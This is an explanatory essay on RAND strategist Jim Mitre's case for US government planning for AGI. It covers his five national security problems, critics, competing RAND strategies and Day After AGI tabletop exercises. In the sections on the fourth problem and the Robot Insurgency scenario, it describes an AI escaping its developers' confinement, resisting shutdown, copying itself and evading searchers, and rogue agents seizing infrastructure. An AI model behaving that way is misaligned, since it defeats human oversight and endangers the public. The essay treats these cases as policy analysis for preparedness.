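# Jim Mitre on how the US government should prepare for artificial general intelligence

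## Who is Jim Mitre, and why does he want the government to plan for AGI now?

Jim Mitre is a US defence strategist and the chief research officer of RAND, a nonprofit public policy research organisation. (He does not work for the MITRE Corporation.) Since February 2025 he has argued, usually with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, that the US government should plan now for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although nobody can say when it will come or in what form. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than humans at nearly all such tasks.

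Mitre has spent most of his career in defence planning. He worked at the Department of Defense for more than a decade, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which set the Pentagon's priorities, and advised the deputy secretary of defense on data and AI. The biography in SMA (2025), a summary of his talk with the same title as the testimony, lists scenario development and force planning among his duties. Force planners decide years in advance which wars the armed forces should be ready for. Between government posts, Mitre was chief strategy officer of Govini, a data analytics firm, and early in his career he co-founded the SITE Institute, a private counterterrorism research group. His degrees are in law and business, and he approaches AGI as a planner rather than a technical specialist.

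Jim Mitre became RAND's senior vice president and chief research officer on 12 January 2026 and now leads all its US-based research, according to RAND (2026). Speaker biographies from 2025 give his earlier post as head of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which he ran while he wrote his main texts on AGI. Matan Chorev, a former State Department planner, took over the division two months after Mitre started his new role, as RAND announced in *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

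Mitre's joint work with Predd comes out of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which began in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes a deliberately mixed group of technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers. The work is now part of a RAND centre directed by Predd, a senior engineer who has been at RAND since 2006 and also works on economic and security competition with China.

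RAND started this research itself and pays for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which says donors have no influence over findings. RAND names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Good Ventures, Longview, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Pew Charitable Trusts among the division's supporters. The list covers the whole division, including its work on biological threats and climate, so it does not show who paid for any particular AGI paper. A sceptic may still fairly note that several of these donors were worried about advanced AI long before RAND's initiative existed.

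### His texts on AGI

Mitre has used the same title, about five hard problems, for a paper, a testimony and two talks, so the list looks more repetitive than it is.

- In February 2025 he and Predd published the original paper, for strategists and policymakers in national security. They describe five problems that AGI could create, from sudden "wonder weapons" to instability between states.
- On 25 March 2025 Mitre testified alone before the Cybersecurity Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He proposed that the five problems serve as a test of the Pentagon's next defence strategy. Mitre (2025), in a video that RAND posted with the testimony, added three requests to the government, one of them for contingency plans.
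- On 28 May 2025 he, Predd and two other RAND researchers spoke at Harvard. The host's notice, Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, has the same theme: AGI is plausible, and uncertainty about it makes life hard for strategists.
- In June 2025 he and Predd opened RAND's newsletter on the subject with their essay on the geopolitics of AGI, written for a broad policy readership. Its point is that planners should accept AGI as a credible possibility.
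- On 10 June 2025 he gave a talk in the speaker series of SMA, a Defense Department research programme. He stressed that progress on one of the five problems may make another worse.
- In September 2025 came an edited volume for scholars and policymakers. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, wrote the papers, and Mitre was one of five editors. The arguments in it are theirs.
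- In late 2025 he and three RAND colleagues wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on threats to humanity. The title gives the conclusion.
- On 19 February 2026 RAND published the video of a webinar, Mitre and Predd (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AGI*, on what policymakers need to know. Threat Beat's *The geopolitics of AGI* gives 20 November as the day of the event.

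Mitre offers a set of problems, a reason to prepare and some requests, but none of these texts sets out a full national strategy with ranked aims and a price for each. RAND has published more ambitious work. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) lays out six model strategies and a few steps that make sense under any of them. In September 2026 RAND followed with a strategy for superintelligence. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), its main advice is that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open.

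### The case for planning

Mitre told the senators that AGI is plausible and its consequences are so profound that the national security community should take it seriously and plan for it.

Mitre spends little time arguing that AGI is plausible. In his testimony he says that leading laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere are in "hot pursuit" of it, which is better evidence of ambition and money than of likely success. In the essay, he and Predd merely accept AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as "a technically credible possibility". That was a modest premise in 2025, and it has since become easier to accept. By November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, with AI already speeding up research.

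Mitre does not predict when AGI will arrive or what form it will take. He told the Senate that both the pace of progress and the shape of a world after AGI were "hotly debated", and the essay includes the phrase "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives". A force planner is more likely to treat this doubt as a reason to prepare for several cases at once than as a reason to wait. A set of plans that covers an early arrival, a late one and a Chinese lead still works when the date is uncertain, unlike a plan that depends on AGI appearing in one particular year at one particular American company.

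Mitre described to the subcommittee a case in which, within a few years, a leading laboratory announces a model that can supply on demand the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans. A workforce that large could find software flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and Mitre expects it would significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The US government knew about the atomic bomb before it existed because the government was paying for the work. By contrast, as Mitre points out in the video, the government is not the developer of AI, and it may learn of a breakthrough late.

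Although Mitre uses the word "profound", he does not necessarily expect catastrophe. The *Bulletin* article examined six ways AI could lead to war, including shifts in the balance of power, accidents and bad machine advice to leaders. According to RAND's summary, he and his co-authors concluded that these were unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence, human oversight and the habit of managing crises would still restrain governments.

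The rest of Mitre's argument weighs the cost of preparing against the harm of being unprepared. If the government plans and AGI never comes, it has wasted some money and staff time. If AGI comes and the government has no plan, officials must improvise a policy during a crisis. Mitre does not give a formula, but his reasoning implies that planning is worthwhile when the chance of AGI arriving, multiplied by the extra harm from meeting it unprepared, is greater than the cost of preparing. To take invented figures, if preparing costs $100 million and would prevent $1 trillion of harm, any chance above one in ten thousand is enough. Mitre can therefore argue for planning without forecasting AGI's arrival.

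Mitre and Predd write that assuming AGI is not a credible possibility runs an unacceptable risk of being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". By this they mean a shortage of ideas. A government could have vast budgets and still have no considered view of what an AGI could do, what a rival would do with one, or which responses would make matters worse. Developing those views takes years, and an agency that has dismissed the possibility of AGI will not have started.

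Predd has made a related case without Mitre. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders seldom get to choose their crises. They cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, which overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which upset Joe Biden's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. This history supports Mitre's point about surprise, but the title goes further than Mitre, who wants the government to plan for AGI as one possibility.

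The argument is weakest on *C*, because preparation can mean very different things. The case is strong for a few analysts and some crisis exercises, which cost almost nothing by Pentagon standards. Reorganising the armed forces around AGI would be enormously expensive, and justifying it would take an estimate of *p*, not just the word "plausible". The same reasoning also applies to engineered pandemics, a war over Taiwan and any other grave possibility, and Mitre gives no method for ranking AGI among them. Preparation also creates a risk of its own. Mitre warns that states may act on what they believe about a rival's AGI as much as on what it can do. Conspicuous American preparation could feed those beliefs.

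### Is AGI too vague to plan for?

In June 2025, the same month as the essay, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender raised a more basic objection. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and refers to no particular imminent technology. They think definitions vary mostly to suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no one-sentence definition. They also argue that talk of AGI helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public money.

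Mitre's definition does little to prevent this. It leaves unclear how many tasks make a "wide variety" and whether the human in "human-level" is an average adult or a specialist. He specifies no test in the testimony or the essay. A contingency plan, meaning a response that officials work out before a crisis, needs a trigger, and officials cannot use "AGI has arrived" as one if they cannot tell whether it has.

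Mitre's best reply would be that the plan does not depend on a threshold. He and Predd call the line between today's AI and AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and they expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether companies cross that line today or tomorrow. His examples to the Senate do not depend on the label either, because an official can find out whether a model can break into defended networks, or coach an amateur through making malware, without first settling whether it counts as AGI. RAND's centre has adopted the same approach and aims to move past disputes over definitions and focus on practical effects.

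This answers the complaint about vagueness but weakens Mitre's rhetoric. If nobody can recognise the threshold, there is no single "moment AGI arrives" when the government could be caught without ideas, only a series of new abilities, any of which might surprise it. This doesn't answer the political complaint that a government that relies on the laboratories' view of the future may end up serving their interests, however carefully it words its plans.

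In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, then declared that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had offered a definition or a test, then compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed. One of these was ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI agent must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so even with an agreed test, whether Astra counted as AGI could have depended on the software used with it.

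Two executives with a great deal of money at stake announced that AGI had arrived, though neither had defined it. This clearly illustrates Hanna and Bender's complaint about definitions. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, likewise found that the meaning of the once technical term had slipped. But the same episode undermines Hanna and Bender's claim that the term refers to no imminent technology. A vague term can still refer to something real, and a model that can master unfamiliar environments without instructions is a serious candidate for AGI.

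For Mitre, the dispute supports the remark about an unknowable threshold and is a reason not to rely on a plan that waits for one. His SMA talk in June 2025 assumed that AGI was "not yet a reality". Fifteen months later, an official whose plan began when AGI arrived would have had to choose between Huang and his critics. Starting the plan when a model could break into a defended network would have given the official something to measure.

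## What are the five problems, and do they amount to a strategy?

The five problems that Mitre presented to the Senate do not amount to a strategy, because he neither ranked them nor explained what to do when they conflict. They are more useful for finding gaps in someone else's strategy.

### How each problem could cause harm

A wonder weapon is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that it cannot hit back. In the cyber version, an AGI exploits weaknesses it finds in the enemy's defences so well that the enemy cannot launch a cyberattack in return. In his SMA talk, Mitre also gave the example of a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. Neither capability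 existed in June 2025, according to the host's summary.

The strike would be decisive only if the attacker had a real lead in AI, because an enemy with a comparable model could find and repair the flaws in its own networks first. The attacker would also have to reach nearly every system the enemy might use to retaliate, including those kept off the internet, and it could not fully rehearse the attack on real networks without risking discovery. Even a perfect strike would prevent only cyber retaliation. A nuclear-armed government whose networks had just been disabled would still have its missiles and might be frightened enough to use them. A cyber wonder weapon therefore looks most useful in a regional war, where a few days of confusion could decide whether an invasion succeeds.

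A systemic shift comes from adopting a technology widely, and the country that gains most may not be the one that invented it. Mitre relies on *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later edited the September 2025 volume with him. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies used them far more effectively in the Second World War.

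Mitre names three military contests that AGI could upset. The first is between hiders and finders. If AGI could pick out submarines from the noise of the ocean, navies that depend on concealment would lose much of their protection. The second is between precision and mass. A force with a few expensive missiles might lose to one that can direct thousands of cheap drones. The third is between centralised and decentralised command, because AGI could let headquarters control far more or let each unit decide more for itself.

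For any of this to alter the balance of power, countries must differ in how well they use AGI. Armed forces with slow purchasing rules and old networks could own the best model and still fall behind. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American strategy should centre on this problem, and that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a marathon of spreading AI through the country. That supports Mitre's second problem but is in tension with his first, because a sudden wonder weapon could decide the contest before AI has spread widely.

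The third problem Mitre raises is that AGI could become a "malicious mentor" to people who want to build dangerous weapons but do not know how. An amateur can already find pieces of dangerous information in textbooks and online, but a mentor would put the steps in order, explain them and help when something went wrong.

Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. The gap is very wide for nuclear weapons, since advice can't produce enriched uranium. It is narrower for pathogens, although growing and spreading them takes laboratory skills that people usually learn by practice. For malware, Mitre's own example, the gap almost disappears because the finished weapon is code, and a model that can explain the code can often write it too. He adds that agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as giving advice, may lower the remaining barriers.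 Malware is therefore the easiest case to believe, and it shows less about biological or nuclear weapons than the problem's title suggests.

Mitre's fourth problem is an AGI with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs. He imagines a system using advanced programming skills to "break out of the box", leaving the computers where its developers confined it and acting across the internet. Such a system could be misaligned, meaning it acts against the intentions of its designers or operators. In the extreme case, loss of control, it resists human efforts to turn it off. Almost any objective is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a system that plans well enough has a reason to prevent one, even if it doesn't fear death or hate people.

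For a loss of control to last, a disobedient model would have to copy itself to machines that its developers do not control, find enough computing power to keep running there and avoid the people looking for it. Large models need racks of expensive chips, whose owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them, so an early escape might end quickly. That protection weakens as models become cheaper to run. Mitre gives no estimate for any of these steps.

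The last problem, instability, could arise before anyone has built AGI. Mitre warns that nations and companies racing for it could bring on the conflict they hope to deter, even if only because of what they believe about a rival's AGI. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is known for explaining why such beliefs can lead to war. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to restrain itself later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

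In a hypothetical example, a government thinks it has an even chance of winning a war today and that fighting would bring losses equal to a fifth of the disputed prize. War is then worth 30 per cent of the prize to it, which is 50 per cent for the chance of winning minus 20 per cent for the losses. War looks better than peace if the government expects a rival with AGI to leave it only 10 per cent next year, but worse if it expects to keep 40 per cent. The choice depends on what the government expects, even if the rival's AGI is identical in both cases or doesn't exist.

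RAND has some evidence that people reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which players discussed how the United States should respond to an imagined AGI crisis. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Mitre's warning, but nobody assigned the players their beliefs, so those who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to believe that being first mattered.

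### Why progress on one problem can set back another

Progress on one problem can make another worse, although the host's summary of Mitre's SMA talk gives no examples. Restricting powerful models to a few vetted laboratories keeps them away from amateurs, but it also slows their adoption by American companies and armed forces. A laboratory that spends six months checking that it can control a new system gives a less careful rival time to catch up. Officials might calm a nervous rival by showing what American AI can do, but the demonstration could teach that rival how to build its own.

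Some measures avoid this conflict. Better network security, for example, makes a splendid first cyber strike harder, helps prevent the theft of a dangerous model, and leaves an escaped AI with fewer machines to occupy. Planners should start with these measures because they require the fewest hard choices.

Mitre proposed using the five problems as a rubric for the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. A reviewer would ask whether the strategy reduces, worsens or fails to address each problem. This is a sensible check against a department's common failure of writing at length about using AI on the battlefield while forgetting that the AI might escape or that an adversary might panic.

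The rubric is still an odd fit for a defence strategy. The Pentagon can adopt AI, protect its networks and decide how to signal to Beijing, but it does not decide which models a private company releases to the public. Other agencies and the companies bear much of the responsibility for two of the five problems: amateurs with dangerous tools, and a commercial model that its developer can no longer control. A good defence strategy could therefore leave both largely untouched. Mitre also did not say how to grade a strategy against the rubric, so the strategy's drafters could satisfy a lenient reviewer with one sentence on each problem.

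### A crash programme to reach AGI first

The rubric reveals more when applied to a national plan, and a good test is the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. SCSP recommended several parallel "moonshots" modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. One would put a world-class AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, with a general in charge. An official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts.

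In his testimony, Mitre did not apply his rubric to the memo. The verdicts below are illustrative, except those from named RAND authors.

The programme does well on wonder weapons. If AGI gives its first owner a decisive advantage, the United States would want to be that owner, and quick construction on military land with direct access for the government would help. The lead would vanish if China stole the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a copy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible, without government help, to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. RAND's judgement supports government protection for laboratories, but it does not by itself support a government race.

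The programme does less for systemic shifts. A cluster on a base near Washington would give some officials an excellent model, but staff at a supply depot in Texas would still have to learn how to use it. SCSP partly anticipates this and asks for money to help civilian departments adopt AI as well. The RAND author who prefers a marathon would presumably still object that the memo treats AGI as something to acquire, although the memo's plans for energy and infrastructure would also help adoption.

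Amateurs would find it harder to misuse a closely guarded government model than one that anybody could download. SCSP would also extend agencies' work against the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons, including export controls, to AGI. But others would learn from a successful programme what was possible, and some would copy it with fewer precautions. The hardest case is open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and SCSP calls for "a simple position" on them without providing one.

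The memo's worst gap concerns artificial entities. SCSP wants the president to have options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that others have turned against the United States, but it does not discuss what officials should do if one of the American moonshots produces a system that resists its own operators. A race also gives the people in charge a reason to shorten testing. A better-designed programme could leave more time for testing, since a government with a comfortable lead could slow down near the end, but SCSP does not propose this.

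The programme would also increase instability. China would see its main rival announce a military-run effort to "secure dominance for the next century", along with plans for attacking AGI systems. American officials might regard those plans as purely defensive, but Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe that. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard a government-led bid for an AI monopoly as destabilising. Schmidt, who founded SCSP, therefore helped to write a warning in March 2025 against much the same kind of project that his think tank had recommended to the incoming administration.

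A reader who considers only who gets AGI first will probably like the memo, but Mitre's other four problems reveal drawbacks that SCSP barely mentions. They also show that the programme could be kept and improved by adding rules for shutting down its own systems and a plan for reassuring China.

### What the list leaves out

Mitre does not give probabilities for the five problems, rank them by importance or explain how to trade one against another, so readers cannot judge from the list whether the programme is worth having.

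Suppose, using invented figures, that the programme cut the chance of China getting a wonder weapon first from 5 per cent to 2, but raised the chance of a major war from 1 per cent to 3. Because the first risk falls by three percentage points and the second rises by two, the programme would reduce the expected harm only if a Chinese wonder weapon were more than two-thirds as bad as the war. Two officials could therefore agree about the five problems and still reach opposite conclusions, if one thought China getting the weapon first was nearly as bad as a war and the other thought it much less bad. The real calculation is harder, since a wonder weapon could itself start the war.

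The lack of any priorities is a weakness, because officials have limited money and attention, and even a judgement as rough as "avoid war first" would help them. Mitre could reply that nobody has reliable numbers and that false precision would be worse than none, but that only justifies leaving out exact probabilities.

RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) offers a rule of this kind. A government should first reject any plan with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe for humanity, then pursue national advantage only among the plans that remain. The paper draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everybody, such as the reason to reduce suffering, and reasons that come from a particular role, such as a president's duty to protect Americans. Nagel thought that both kinds were legitimate and that reasoning could not remove the tension between them. The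 paper argues that national leaders face the same tension over AI.

Applying this rule to the SCSP memo would put loss of control and major war ahead of the race with China. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, and the people who want the programme would have an incentive to estimate the risk as low. Even so, the rule would give officials a stated limit to argue about, which Mitre's list does not.

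### From problems to strategies

Mitre's colleagues Mazarr and Agachi have since tried to supply what the list lacks. They surveyed existing AI strategy documents and concluded in November 2025 that the United States was paying too little attention to a comprehensive national strategy. They thought the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered a wide range of short- and medium-term steps but did not provide such a strategy. They offer six model strategies to help officials develop one.

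Much of their concern falls under systemic shifts. They expect national power to depend on applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the armed forces, which may happen more slowly than enthusiasts claim. Their work therefore has a clearer focus than Mitre's list. The steps they recommend under any of the six strategies are attractive for the same reason as better network security, but people can agree on these easy steps and still disagree about whether to race.

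RAND's work in 2026 gave more weight to survival and stability. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) named two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and competing powers must remain stable enough to make that possible. The paper in effect put Mitre's fourth and fifth problems first, though he was not one of its five authors.

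Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are more specific in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, inspired by developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Once each superpower could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, neither gained much by attacking first. If American AI could likewise survive an attack and keep working, a rival would gain less from striking it, and Washington would have less reason to panic about coming second. This is the best answer among these papers to Mitre's worry about trade-offs, because one policy reduces both the value of a wonder weapon and the temptation to start a war. It works less well against an AGI that its own developers cannot control, since a resilient AI system may also be harder to turn off.

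The broadest of these plans is "Freedom of Action", RAND's September 2026 strategy for superintelligence. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, names no authors in his summary of it and does not mention Mitre, so the strategy is evidence of RAND's thinking but not necessarily of Mitre's.

The strategy is meant to preserve America's ability to secure an advantage while ensuring that humanity survives and keeps control over its future. It has four parts: building a society in which humans and AI can coexist, developing tools to monitor AI and verify agreements, overhauling the national security agencies, and helping citizens, firms and governments to respond. RAND compares seven archetypal strategies and identifies five uncertainties that affect the choice. These are how close the danger is, whether humans and AI can coexist, whether people can cooperate to restrain AI, whether one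 actor can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it would make most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others | One country can gain a decisive lead, and the United States can keep it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China | Coexistence and international cooperation are both possible |
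| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, release AI in phases and prepare to recover from incidents | Coexistence is possible |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set limits | Danger is close, and countries can cooperate on restraint |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Danger is close, and governments can suppress AI programmes |
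| Continuity of society | Create scattered, self-sustaining settlements protected against AI | Prevention has failed, and coexistence is impossible |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to produce safety | Danger is distant, or slower progress would be more dangerous |

The uncertainties improve on the five problems because they connect facts about the world to decisions. Mitre warns that AGI might produce a wonder weapon. RAND adds that a unilateral strategy may be sensible if a lasting, decisive lead is possible, but that if it isn't, no single country can use AI to dictate terms to the rest. An intelligence agency could at least begin to collect evidence on whether such a lead is possible.

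Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration. Spending money to keep the other choices available may not be enough, because some close sooner than others. A moratorium depends on ways to check that other countries have stopped, which take years to develop and negotiate. Acceleration needs no such agreement and can start at once. A government that waits for proof that danger is near may find that only Acceleration, Deterrence and the settlements are left.

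## What does he want the government to do?

When Mike Rounds, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee, asked at a hearing how America could keep developing AI without losing sight of the dangers, Mitre said the government should understand the technology, look for military uses and prepare for contingencies. His reply is in the official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), but none of the three requests appears in his written testimony. Early in his testimony at the hearing, he had asked what the US government would do if a leading company announced a model equal to a million top programmers, but he did not answer the question himself.

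### A million programmers

Mitre did not say why he chose this example, but it suited a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and senators could follow it without first deciding what counts as AGI.

Whether such a model would favour attackers or defenders depends on what slows each of them down. Both have to find a flaw. The attacker then has to write code that exploits it and reach a computer that still has it, while the defender has to write a repair and get every hospital, bank and power company to install it. A million programmers would speed up most of the attacker's work, but they could not make a hospital restart its computers in the middle of the day to install a repair.

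Suppose, for illustration, that attackers need 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, while defenders need 10 days to write a repair and another 30 to install it. Attackers then have 10 days to strike. If AI cuts developing the attack and writing the repair to one day each, but installation still takes 30, attackers have 30 days to strike, so defenders are worse off even though both sides are faster.

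Defenders do better if they get the model first. A software company can then use it to find and fix flaws in its own code before selling a product, so customers don't have to install patches for them later. A sensible answer to Mitre's question would therefore be to ask the model's developer to delay the release and, in the meantime, lend the model to the people who maintain the most important software.

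Evidence from 2026 supports part of his worry. By mid-November, the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, a share that has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026.

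Repairs have lagged badly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent had therefore been fixed, although some of the reports were presumably recent.

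So far the result has been a lot of repair work and no digital catastrophe. But these figures are weak evidence about the risk of the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre fears, because a government planning one would keep the flaws it found secret.

### The three requests

Mitre's first request is that the government test what each new model can do, because private companies build the technology and, he told the senators, release models "into the world with no user manual". He wanted the tests to cover cyberattack and cyberdefence, and whether a model could help an amateur design a dangerous pathogen. Running them takes skilled staff and access to the models, preferably before release.

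Mitre also wants the government to talk regularly with AI companies. Rounds asked whether industry and the Pentagon had a standing forum for exchanging questions and ideas, and Mitre answered, "Not in a structured and systematic way." He wanted a setting where people with security clearances could discuss sensitive matters. His example of a surprise was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had left Americans wondering that winter how large their lead was.

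Mitre thought the Pentagon's main failing was not looking far enough ahead. He wanted it to work with the leading developers on what AI might do in two to five years, though he said he did not know how well the department already understood this. Officials from Cyber Command and two other defence organisations had briefed the senators in a closed session that afternoon, so the department may have known more than a public witness could tell.

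Mitre left open the hardest part of this request, which is whether a company may refuse a test. Someone has to decide this, because a company that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to refuse. When Jacky Rosen, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked about guardrails, Mitre said he would defer to the government on whether regulation was appropriate.

Second, Mitre wanted the government to experiment with AI by looking for military applications, including possible routes to a wonder weapon, and by giving the technology to the operators who would use it in service. That requires enough computing power and suitable networks, which have to be classified for much military work. Good computing tools would also help the government keep technical staff, who in his experience join for the mission but want to develop their skills.

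Another witness, Dan Tadross of the AI company Scale, complained that the Pentagon had not launched a new AI programme in nearly a decade. Tadross had a commercial interest in the matter, but Mitre was similarly impatient. Mitre was more cautious about what happens after the military adopts AI. He asked whether weapons that depend on AI might need kill switches, and whether the armed forces could cut a misbehaving model off from other systems. An experiment would meet his second request without testing the off switch, but it would not address his worry about loss of control.

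His third request was for contingency plans. He gave two cases, a loss of control and a technological surprise that puts China ahead, but did not supply plans for them. A usable plan for either needs a trigger, an official who decides, the legal power to act and people who have practised. In a loss of control, for example, someone must know who can order a private data centre to disconnect, and what to do if the model is also running abroad.

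Officials seem to take the first case seriously. In a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half the respondents worked or had worked at the Defense Department.

Mitre did not name an agency, a budget or a deadline in any of his three requests, though an answer at a hearing leaves little room for detail. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more precise (CNAS 2025). It wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead the government's work on AI risks, with enough money to do it. It also proposed a working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office, and a fallback plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary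 arrangements fail. These proposals would be easier to turn into law than Mitre's, although CNAS was nearly as brief as he was on contingency plans.

### Rehearsing the crisis

Chorev and Predd made the fullest case for such plans in a July 2025 essay. They observe that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind earlier crises, including the Arab revolutions that drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause comparable upsets this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. They want leaders to be ready to change their strategies whether or not they believe the optimists about AI, since ideas that look unnecessary today may look obvious afterwards.

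A contingency plan has a practical advantage because officials who disagree about the right AI strategy can still agree on whom to call if a model escapes. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because Chorev and Predd chose crises that happened. A fair test would also count the plans governments wrote for crises that never came, and the plans that proved useless when a crisis did come.

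RAND practices scenario planning through its Day After AGI exercises, in which players act as senior US officials. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers first used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation, then adapted it to a cyber crisis during an imagined war between Iran and the United States.

Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players form the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead and recommend a response. The scenario then moves to a later point, when the situation has usually worsened, and they have to reconsider their response. Notetakers record which judgments the decisions depended on, and which tools and plans the players wished they had.

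RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by autumn 2025, according to its researcher Rich Girven. He says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND now says it has run hundreds of sessions. Mitre is not an author of any of the three reports described here, but he headed the division that produced the two from 2025.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions in which players learn that China is about to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed a threshold that it regards as AGI and asks for government help. According to Girven, even experienced policymakers struggled. They could not judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. They often favoured more capital and looser energy rules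 for American companies, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. These sessions support Mitre's first request more directly than his third, because a plan is of little use if officials can't tell whether the event that should trigger it has occurred.

The second report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, by Smith, Boudreaux, Michael Vermeer and Predd (2025), concerns loss of control. It describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun to seize factories.

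The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first few days could ruin the response.

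Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting power and water systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. But players did not know which machines the government could shut down, or how. They wanted backup systems, communications that a rogue AI could not corrupt, and a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. They could not agree on whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves. They thought the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan.

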